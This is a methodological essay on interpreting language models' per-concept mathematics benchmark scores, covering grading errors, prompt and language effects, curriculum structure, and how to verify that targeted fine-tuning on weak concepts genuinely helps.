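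No single prompt suits every model, since the worked examples that tripled Qwen-14B's score roughly halved LLaMA2-70B's. The best check is to rerun the lowest-scoring concepts with two or three prompts chosen in advance and report all the results. Picking the best prompt for each concept afterwards inflates the scores, because some prompts will score highest by luck. LLaMA2-13B gained only 6 points from the step-by-step prompt on the English elementary items, so prompting probably doesn't explain its scores of 0 to 12% on cones, spheres and cylinders.

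Most current models reason at length without being told to, so they can run out of space before answering if the evaluator limits the output length. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) compared models under the same output limit and found that a Qwen model often reached the limit on MATH problems before giving an answer, while a DeepSeek model failed in a different mix of ways. Cut-off answers will lower scores most on concepts with long solutions. Evaluators should count these answers separately and repeat those items with a higher limit.

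### Correct answers marked wrong

ConceptMath counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. One of its worked examples asks for the solutions of −x² − 2x + 8 > 0 and gives the interval (−4, 2) as the answer. A model that answers −4 < x < 2 is also right, but a literal comparison would reject it. This problem rarely arises with addition, so strict matching can make a model look weaker at inequalities than it is.

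More flexible grading programs also reject many correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based program had rejected. In 38.5% of cases, two language models both graded the answer correct, and a manual check of 200 of these cases found one mistake. For Chinese school mathematics, the share was over 50%. The most common causes were ordinary words in the answer and differences in formatting or notation, such as how intervals and inequalities were written.

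The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so its effect on a score depends on how many answers were rejected. If a model has 10 of 20 inequality items marked correct and 38.5% of the other 10 are also right, its true score is about 69% instead of 50%.

Science is harder to grade this way than mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such programs, rule-based ones accept 86 to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average, but only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that wrong rejections are most common when the answer is a list or text, and are a bigger problem in physics and engineering than in economics, where more of the questions are multiple-choice. A profile that covers several subjects can therefore show differences between them that come mostly from the grading.

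The reference answer can also be wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 problems from GSM8K and examined those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the reference. It found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions, and there may be more among the problems where o3 agreed with the reference. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes a competition problem whose answer is ½√x, but the dataset has "½, √x", and the stray comma makes automatic grading reject the correct answer. ConceptMath's own worked examples also contain an error. Given a + b = 3 and ab = 1, the solution gives a⁵ + b⁵ as 138, but the correct value is 123.

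Errors like these distort scores more when they cluster. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which rechecked part of that benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the virology questions as published and first on those without errors. But faulty reference answers don't explain every failure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) cleaned up fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems.

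The simplest way to check a single low score is to read the answers marked wrong. A score of 30% on 20 items leaves only 14 to read. The accepted answers matter less, because rule-based grading programs rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics. The evaluator should also read the rejected answers for a few concepts with average scores, because otherwise only the lowest scores get corrected upwards.

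Reading the answers can also reveal what the model got wrong. Wu and colleagues give examples from LLaMA2-13B:

| Concept | The model's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | π × 3² × 5 = 30π | Right formula, but the result is 45π |
| Perimeter | 16 + 18 + 16 + 18 = 72 | Right method, but the sum is 68 |
| Polygons | An interior angle of 120° means n × 120 = 360, so 3 sides | Wrong rule, since the polygon has 6 sides |

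The first two answers lower the model's scores on cylinders and perimeter, but its mistakes were in arithmetic. An evaluator could ask it to calculate 3² × 5 as a separate question. If it often fails such calculations, more examples about cylinders may not fix the problem.

### Hard for every model or only for this one

Even with perfect grading, a low score can mean that the concept is hard for all models. To find out, an evaluator needs the scores of several models on the same items. Let $s_{mk}$ be the score of model $m$ on concept $k$, $\bar{s}_m$ the model's average over all concepts, $\bar{s}_k$ the concept's average over all models, and $\bar{s}$ the grand average. The part of the score that is specific to this model and this concept is

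$$\text{remainder} = s_{mk} - \bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_k + \bar{s}.$$

Suppose all the models together average 70% overall and 50% on cylinders, so cylinders are 20 points harder than usual. A model that averages 80% should then score about 60% on cylinders. If it scores 55%, it is 25 points below its own average, but the difficulty of cylinders accounts for 20 of those points. The remaining difference is 55 − 80 − 50 + 70 = −5 points, which could easily be chance with only twenty items.

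The other 20 points may come from the concept or from an unusually hard set of items. A second set of items from a different source can help tell these apart.

The table by grade that Mishra and colleagues published in 2024 allows the same comparison with real models. GPT-4o's lowest score was 64% in grade 8, far below its average of 91% over the nine grades. But the 22 models in the table averaged 44% in grade 8 and 74% overall, so the expected score for GPT-4o is only 61%. (These averages are new calculations from the scores of the 22 models, because the table's own row of averages doesn't match them.)

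This calculation goes wrong for easy material. GPT-4o scored 98% in kindergarten mathematics, but its expected score is 109%, so an almost perfect result looks like a weakness. A common remedy is to convert every percentage to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, before adding and subtracting, then convert the result back. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100%, so the expected score can't go above 100%.

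| GPT-4o | Score | Expected, using percentages | Expected, using log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 98% | 109% | 98% |
| Grade 7 | 89% | 72% | 81% |
| Grade 8 | 64% | 61% | 74% |

GPT-4o did better than expected in grade 7 on both scales. The scales give different results for grade 8, so we can't tell from this comparison whether GPT-4o had a weakness of its own there. It is safer to call a weakness specific to one model only when it appears on both scales.

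Whether the distinction matters depends on who is using the score. A developer whose model fails where similar models succeed has good reason to look for a gap in the training data. A score of 55% on cylinders is equally bad for a teacher who needs help with that topic whether or not other models do better, but the comparison shows whether switching models would help.

### Languages and stories

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 84% on ConceptMath's English middle-school items and 64% on the Chinese ones. Most of the other models also did much worse on the Chinese items. As in elementary school, the two lists hold different concepts. The English one includes addition, percentages and prime numbers, and the Chinese one includes parabolas, inverse proportion and angles in circles. The problems differ too. The gap therefore combines the effects of language, concepts and individual items. The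 scores don't show how much each contributes, so they don't establish that the models were worse at mathematics in Chinese.

A fair comparison between languages needs the same problems in both, and even then the translations can be misleading. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) used MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French. But the grading program didn't recognize French number formats, in which 2.000 means two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. After the same repairs to the English set, the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

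Part of that improvement comes from how Peter and colleagues repaired the questions. They found translations that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and kept retranslating or rewording each question until models could solve it. This would also remove questions that were correct but hard in that language. The gain from the number format doesn't have this problem and alone accounts for more than half of the original gap. Some real differences between languages also remained for smaller models. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, for example, solved 99.6% of the problems in English but only 81.2% in Swahili.

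A problem's wording can matter as much as its language. For *From Abstract to Contextual*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from MATH and the AIME competitions as practical scenarios. In the simpler version, the quantities become things such as parts of an energy system, but the mathematics stays the same. In the harder version, the solver also has to work out some of the numbers given in the original, for instance that there are 25 indicator lights if they form exactly 300 different pairs. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the scenarios, and three people with experience in competition mathematics reviewed them.

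The study tested 61 models. Both open and proprietary models lost an average of 13 points when problems were presented as simple scenarios. On the harder scenarios, open models lost 34 points and proprietary models lost 20. GPT-5 solved 90% of the AIME 2025 problems in their original form, 80% as simple scenarios and 67% as harder ones. It attempted each version of the 30 problems only once, so the drop from 90% to 80% amounts to three problems, which is much less convincing than the pattern across all the models.

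Cao and colleagues then looked at scenarios that three strong models had failed even though they could solve the original problem. GPT-5 classified about 80% of the mistakes as formulation errors, meaning that the model had turned the story into the wrong mathematical problem. Errors in calculation or logic were much rarer.

The true effect of putting a problem into a story may be somewhat smaller than 13 points, because some of the stories are flawed. In one published example, the original problem allows whole numbers up to and including 729, but in the story a drone's steps "must remain below" that limit, which, read strictly, excludes 729 and changes the answer. Another story limits "the time" for one turn of a gear to six rotations per minute, which confuses time with speed. The harder version also adds steps to the solution, so its larger drop isn't due to wording alone.

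These are competition problems, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for school concepts. But a similar difference can easily enter a concept profile if the cylinder items are all about tanks and soup cans while the equation items are already written in symbols. To check this, an evaluator can rewrite the cylinder items as bare questions ("Find the volume of a cylinder with radius 3 and height 5") and compare the results item by item. If the model solves the bare versions, its errors on the originals come from reading the stories.

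### Are school concepts the right categories?

A low score can pass all these checks and still be hard to interpret. When a pupil fails at fractions, a teacher expects trouble with later topics that depend on them. That expectation is reasonable because pupils mostly learn mathematics in the order the curriculum sets out. Language models learn from text that doesn't follow this order, so a model that scores low on fractions may not have trouble with the later topics.

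Cui and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with eight models and the records of 18,066 students. They had labelled their questions with concepts from the New York State list, which also shows which concepts build on which. They used it to identify each question's prerequisites. One question counts as a prerequisite of another only if every concept it needs leads up to a concept that the other needs. A question has about 16 prerequisites on average. For each question that a student or model got right, they calculated how many of its prerequisites that student or model also got right.

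| | Questions right | Prerequisites right, on average | All prerequisites right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |

The last column exaggerates the disorder, because one mistake among 16 prerequisites is enough to count. The first two columns are more informative. If a model's mistakes had nothing to do with the order of the curriculum, it would get about as many prerequisites right as questions in general. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two differ by only 0.9 points, compared with 14 points for students. Claude's success on an advanced question is therefore almost no evidence that it solved the easier ones.

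Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge lacks the structure of human knowledge. They argue that the prerequisite order should apply to any reliable reasoner because it comes from mathematics. For example, a model that can solve 3 × 3 but not 3 + 3 has probably memorized the answer. In a second experiment, they gave models three solved prerequisite questions before the main question. This helped less than examples of the same skill, and often no more than random examples.

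But grading and translation errors could produce the same pattern. The models received English translations of questions originally written in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16% of them, although the published examples are simple school problems and its predecessor solved over 99% of the English problems in the corrected MGSM. Many of its failures may therefore come from translation errors or the format of its answers. Such failures would affect easy and advanced questions alike, making the model's knowledge look disordered. Repeating the analysis after someone has read the rejected answers would show how much of the gap remains.

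Other studies suggest that models learn skills in a particular order, though not necessarily the school's. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine models on 91 small tasks during training, such as putting a word into capitals or finding a number in a passage. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They mostly learned tasks that combine two skills after learning the separate skills. These dependencies are simpler than those in a curriculum, because the researchers built the combined tasks directly from the separate ones.

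*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained a model only on text suitable for elementary school, up to grade 5. The model was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although children learn single-digit division first. Some neighbouring school standards also differ mainly in how fluently a child should perform the same operation, which may mean little for a model. The grades were still informative, because the model did about as well on elementary mathematics as a similar model trained on unfiltered text but fell increasingly behind it in later grades. The topics a curriculum covers can therefore match what a model knows even when their order doesn't match the model's strengths.

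The results of Mishra and colleagues also fit poorly with the order of school grades. All 22 models in their table did better on grade 6 than on grade 5, by 22 points on average. The study tested only some standards from each grade, so the gap may reflect which ones were chosen, but it still shows that a grade label is a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more basic objection to using school tests for models. A few well-chosen questions can test a person's understanding of a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in familiar ways. A model that misunderstands it differently may answer those questions correctly and still fail a task that any pupil who passed them would get right. High scores are therefore doubtful too. A model that solves 19 of 20 standard cylinder questions may still fail one that a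 teacher would consider easier.

The main argument for using curricula is that they are useful to people. Mishra and colleagues point out that a curriculum has clear definitions, makes gaps in coverage visible, and allows direct comparisons with what students have to learn. A school choosing a model for its geometry lessons needs to know how well the model answers geometry questions, regardless of how it learned the answers.

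There is a strong case for reporting scores by school concept, but it doesn't justify using them to infer how a model's knowledge fits together. If a model scores badly on fractions, an evaluator who also wants to know how well it does algebra should test that directly.

An evaluator can test whether a concept is a useful category for models. She splits the concept's items into two halves and calculates each model's remainder on both. If the models that do unexpectedly badly on one half also tend to do so on the other, the concept captures a real difference between models. With only ten items in each half, the test requires many models. If no such pattern appears, a separate score for the concept adds little to a comparison of those models, and she may as well combine it with neighbouring concepts.

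## Training on weak concepts and checking the repair

A developer who finds that a model is weak on certain concepts, such as cylinders, can fine-tune it, or train it further, on material about those concepts. The developer usually mixes in general material so that the model doesn't get worse at everything else, then tests the model again. The new results are hard to interpret because scores on the weakest concepts can rise even if the training taught the model nothing about them.

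### ConceptMath's attempt on LLaMA2-13B

Wu and colleagues tried this method on the ten English elementary concepts where LLaMA2-13B scored lowest. To find training material, they built a classifier that assigns each problem to a concept. They trained it from Baichuan2-13B, an open Chinese-English model, on ten extra problems per concept. The classifier correctly labeled 92.5% of English problems and 86.9% of Chinese ones. They used it to search OpenWebMath, a large public collection of mathematical web pages, and kept 495 samples, about 50 for each of the ten concepts.

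They then trained one version of LLaMA2-13B only on MetaMathQA, a public set of general mathematics problems, and another on MetaMathQA plus the 495 samples. The table gives the results as numbers of correct answers, converted from their percentages.

| Concept | Items | Before training | General data | General data and the 495 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | 17 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Spheres | 17 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
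| Polygons | 18 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Rational number | 17 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Cylinders | 17 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Angles | 17 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability | 16 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Perimeter | 19 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Volume | 18 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Proportional | 18 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| All ten | 174 | 27 | 62 | 93 |
| The other 33 | 612 | 319 | 362 | 373 |

Wu and colleagues report that the mean score on the ten concepts rose from 15.3% to 36.9% with general data and to 53.4% with both kinds. The 36.9% figure is slightly wrong, because the ten scores behind it average 35.3%. On the other 33 concepts, the mean rose from 51.9% to 58.1% and then 60.7%.

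### How much of the rise is real

The rise from 15.3% to 53.4% exaggerates the effect of training, because Wu and colleagues chose the ten concepts for their low scores and then tested the trained versions on the same items. Shrinking the ten scores towards the model's average, under the assumptions of the earlier cylinder example, gives a mean of about 26%. The untrained model would therefore probably have scored about 11 points higher on new items through regression to the mean alone.

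On the same items, regression to the mean can occur only if the model changes. Wu and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, so the untrained model would have repeated its answers and scored 15.3% again. Any training changes some of the answers that a model only just gets right or wrong. On concepts picked for their low scores, the model has many narrow misses that could become correct and few narrow successes that it could lose. Even useless training would therefore tend to raise the mean score, though the published scores don't show by how much.

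The results with general data fit this explanation. MetaMathQA was not chosen to target the ten weak concepts, yet training on it raised accuracy by 20 points on those ten and by 7 on the other 33. Regression to the mean would produce such a gap, but weak concepts also have more room to improve, which would have the same effect. Some of the rise on all 43 concepts could also come from the model learning the expected answer format, since ConceptMath counts only exact matches as correct.

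The comparison between the two trained versions largely avoids the problem, because neither version's scores influenced the choice of concepts. The version with the 495 samples solved 93 of the 174 items, and the other version solved 62. McNemar's test requires the results for each item, which Wu and colleagues don't give, but even in the least favourable case, where the two versions never solve the same item, the p-value is below 0.02. Treating the two scores as independent gives a p-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the version with the 495 samples is better on these ten concepts taken together.

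The evidence is much weaker for single concepts. The biggest rise, from 4 to 12 out of 16 on probability, would have a p-value of at least 0.008 in McNemar's exact test, above the Bonferroni limit of 0.005 for ten concepts. Four concepts (probability, rational number, volume and perimeter) account for 22 of the 31 additional correct answers. Cones and spheres, the two concepts whose weakness passed the strictest test earlier, gained only one correct answer each, which isn't evidence of improvement. Cones went from 3 to 4 out of 17, and the two concepts still look weak, with 10 of 34 correct between them.

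It is also unclear whether the 495 samples helped because they were about the right concepts. The other version received no extra web material in their place, so the comparison combines the effect of targeting with the effect of more varied data. The 33 untargeted concepts provide a partial check, because accuracy on them should also have risen if the web samples were just good general practice. It rose by less than 2 points, compared with 18 points on the ten targeted concepts. This suggests that targeting mattered, although the weaker concepts would probably have gained more from any additional data. Training a third version on 495 random samples from OpenWebMath would have been a much better test.

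The samples may also have been less well targeted than the classifier's 92.5% accuracy suggests. That accuracy appears to have been measured on problems that belong to one of the listed concepts, but most mathematical web pages don't. If 1 page in 1,000 is about cones, and the classifier's 7.5% of errors are spread evenly over the 42 other concepts, it would wrongly assign about 0.18% of the other pages to cones. Among 1,000 pages, it would then assign about one to cones correctly and nearly two incorrectly. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 495 samples were on target. If many weren't, better-targeted samples might have helped more.

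### Test questions in the training data

Some of ConceptMath's problems come from websites, so a classifier that searches OpenWebMath for similar problems could find the original pages. GPT-4's rewording makes copied text harder to spot, but a model can still benefit from a solution it has seen.

The contamination checks covered existing models, not the two trained versions, so they don't rule out leaked test items as an explanation for the gain. The paper also doesn't report comparing the 495 samples with the test items. Leaked items would have to explain about half of the 31 additional correct answers to make the evidence weak, since the lead would then be 78 to 62, with a p-value of about 0.08. Nobody can rule out that much leakage without looking, though it seems like a lot. Someone with the original wording of the 174 problems could search the samples for them in an afternoon.

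### Experiments with better controls

Zeng and colleagues avoided most of these problems when they tested whether the weaknesses found by EvalTree are useful for training. They split MATH into 4,000 items for finding weaknesses and 1,000 for testing. EvalTree found nine weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o mini wrote 128 practice problems with solutions, each about a random one of the nine. For comparison, they trained other versions of the model on 128 problems written from a general description of mathematical reasoning, or from nine weaknesses named by the older methods TextDiff and QualEval. They repeated every training run five times with different random seeds.

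Training on problems based on the weaknesses EvalTree found raised accuracy on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%. This 3.7-point gain was 2.5 times the gain from the general description, which was therefore about 1.5 points. A second experiment used a small code-writing model and DS-1000, a test of data science programming, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. On both tests, EvalTree's problems raised accuracy more than problems based on the two older methods, and slightly more than real items from the part of the benchmark used to find weaknesses.

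This is good evidence that knowing a model's weaknesses helps in choosing what to train it on. But Zeng and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the model improved on the nine weaknesses in particular. The lead over the general description on MATH is only about 22 of the 1,000 test questions, and the standard errors (0.3 points on both tests) cover differences between training runs but not the choice of test questions. The exact grouping may not matter much. A tree built by a different clustering method gave about the same result on MATH (52.9%), although its result on DS-1000 was 3.5 points lower.

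GPT-4o mini may write many similar problems from a single general description, while any nine descriptions will make the problems more varied. The older methods, TextDiff and QualEval, also supplied nine descriptions, so the number of descriptions can't explain EvalTree's lead over them. This is one reason to prefer the comparison with those two methods.

He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, went further and looked at what a model did wrong in each solution, instead of only at which problems it failed. ICLR published the work the following year as *STAT* (2026). The method has three stages:

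1. The small model being trained, called the student, solves 1,000 problems from the MATH test set. A second model scores each step of its solutions, and the problems with low-scoring steps count as difficult. About 500 of these go on to the next stage.
2. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, reads the student's solutions to the difficult problems and names two or three skills that each one lacked, from a list of 128.
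3. The student trains on problems that need the missing skills. These are either existing problems from the MATH training set or new ones that a stronger model writes.

The second stage can produce training data quite different from what a search for similar problems would find. In one example, the student handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly but failed to solve the equation at the end. A search would have found more ellipse problems, while STAT produced an equation to solve.

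The table gives accuracy on the other 4,000 test problems. Each trained version of a model learned from 9,500 question-solution pairs.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Ordinary MATH training problems | 27.8% | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| Existing problems similar to the difficult ones | 27.4% | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| New problems similar to the difficult ones | 28.4% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
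| Existing problems for missing skills | 32.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| New problems for missing skills | 34.5% | 50.2% | 59.4% |

Choosing training data by the skills a model lacked beat every control on all three models. The comparison between the two kinds of existing problems is especially convincing because both came from the same pool and were used in equal amounts. The size of the benefit is less certain, since He and colleagues report one training run per method and the lead over the best control is under 2 points for Qwen2.5 3B. They also chose each method's learning rate, which controls how strongly training changes the model, by its accuracy on MATH. If they used the test problems to do this, all the trained scores would be slightly inflated.

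Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they also measured the smallest model's weak skills separately. Its accuracy rose by more than 10 points on five of the ten skills it most often lacked.

The diagnosis was rough: when Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the missing skills instead, it agreed with only 43% of GPT-4o mini's choices. Targeting missing skills may work even when many of the labels are wrong, or the benefit may come mostly from extra practice in basic algebra, a skill all three models often lacked. He and colleagues could have tested these explanations by training one model on another's missing skills. If that worked just as well, a developer could use one list of common weaknesses for many models instead of profiling each one.

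Later work outside school subjects also supports targeted training. *CRAFT* compared targeted with untargeted training on four small models in finance and law, using 1,000 examples each, and tested them on 13 benchmarks not used in the diagnosis. Data based on failed grading criteria gave the best average for all four models in finance and for three of four in law. The reported uncertainty comes from running each trained model several times, so it doesn't include variation from repeating the training. *LegendBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand legends, trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from its weakest areas and another on randomly chosen examples. With equal training budgets, the targeted copy improved more on held-out items.

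Targeted data doesn't always work, though. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tested it on the nine types of grammar on which a very small model scored below chance. For each type, examples of that type made up 1% of the model's training text. Accuracy improved substantially on eight of the nine. On the ninth it fell from 49% to 46%, and the study suggests that this type may need many more examples. A developer who looked only at the average over the nine types would have missed this drop.

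### How to confirm a repair

These experiments suggest a procedure that a developer can follow with ordinary means:

1. Separate the items for choosing from the items for confirming before looking at any scores, and keep variants of the same problem on the same side. With only 17 items per concept, splitting them leaves too few on each side, so it is better to use all of them for choosing and write new ones for the concepts that look weak.
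2. Read the wrong answers on the chosen concepts before collecting data, in case the model lacks a different skill from the one in the concept's name.
3. Remove training material that overlaps with either set of items, and search for the original wording if someone has reworded the items since.
4. Train a targeted version and a control from the same starting model. Both get the same general data, and the control gets as much untargeted material as the other version gets targeted material, from the same source. Repeat each run with several random seeds.
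5. Compare the two versions on the confirming items, first for all the weak concepts together and then for each one.
6. Compare them on the concepts that the training did not target.

The confirming items stay useful only while they don't influence decisions. A developer who retrains the model five times and keeps the version with the best confirming score has again picked a lucky result, and needs new items to measure that version.

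The number of items needed for the fifth step depends on whether the developer wants to test the concepts together or one at a time. With 20 new items for each of six concepts, a single comparison between two versions can reliably detect a difference of about 13 points across all six. (This assumes scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results on an item.) The 18-point difference in ConceptMath would be large enough to detect. For one concept with 20 items, the difference would have to be about 31 points, so a developer who needs to know whether the model has improved on cylinders would need more cylinder items.

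To show that performance on the untargeted concepts didn't get worse, the developer needs an interval for the difference, because a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a loss. In ConceptMath, the version with the 495 samples solved 11 more of the 612 untargeted items than the control. With the same assumed correlation, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so a large loss is unlikely.

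Mixing in general data reduces the risk of such losses but doesn't remove it. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a model for industrial purchasing, trained on about 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and 40 billion from its own field. In a smaller trial for the same project, training on industrial texts rewritten in a single style improved the model's industrial knowledge more than training on the originals, but left its score on the general benchmark MMLU-Pro about a point lower. Rewriting the texts in many styles avoided that loss.

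The check should also cover concepts outside the developer's original list. ConceptMath reports results for MetaMath-13B, which is LLaMA2-13B trained on MetaMathQA, the same general data used in the repair experiment. With the plain prompt, it scored 54% on the English elementary items, 10 points more than LLaMA2-13B. But its score was lower than LLaMA2-13B's on the Chinese elementary items (11%, down from 20%) and the Chinese middle-school items (21%, down from 33%). With worked examples in the prompt, it did slightly better than LLaMA2-13B on both Chinese sets, so it had probably not lost the mathematics. Still, a school asking it plain questions in Chinese would have had a worse model, and testing the 33 English concepts could not have shown that.
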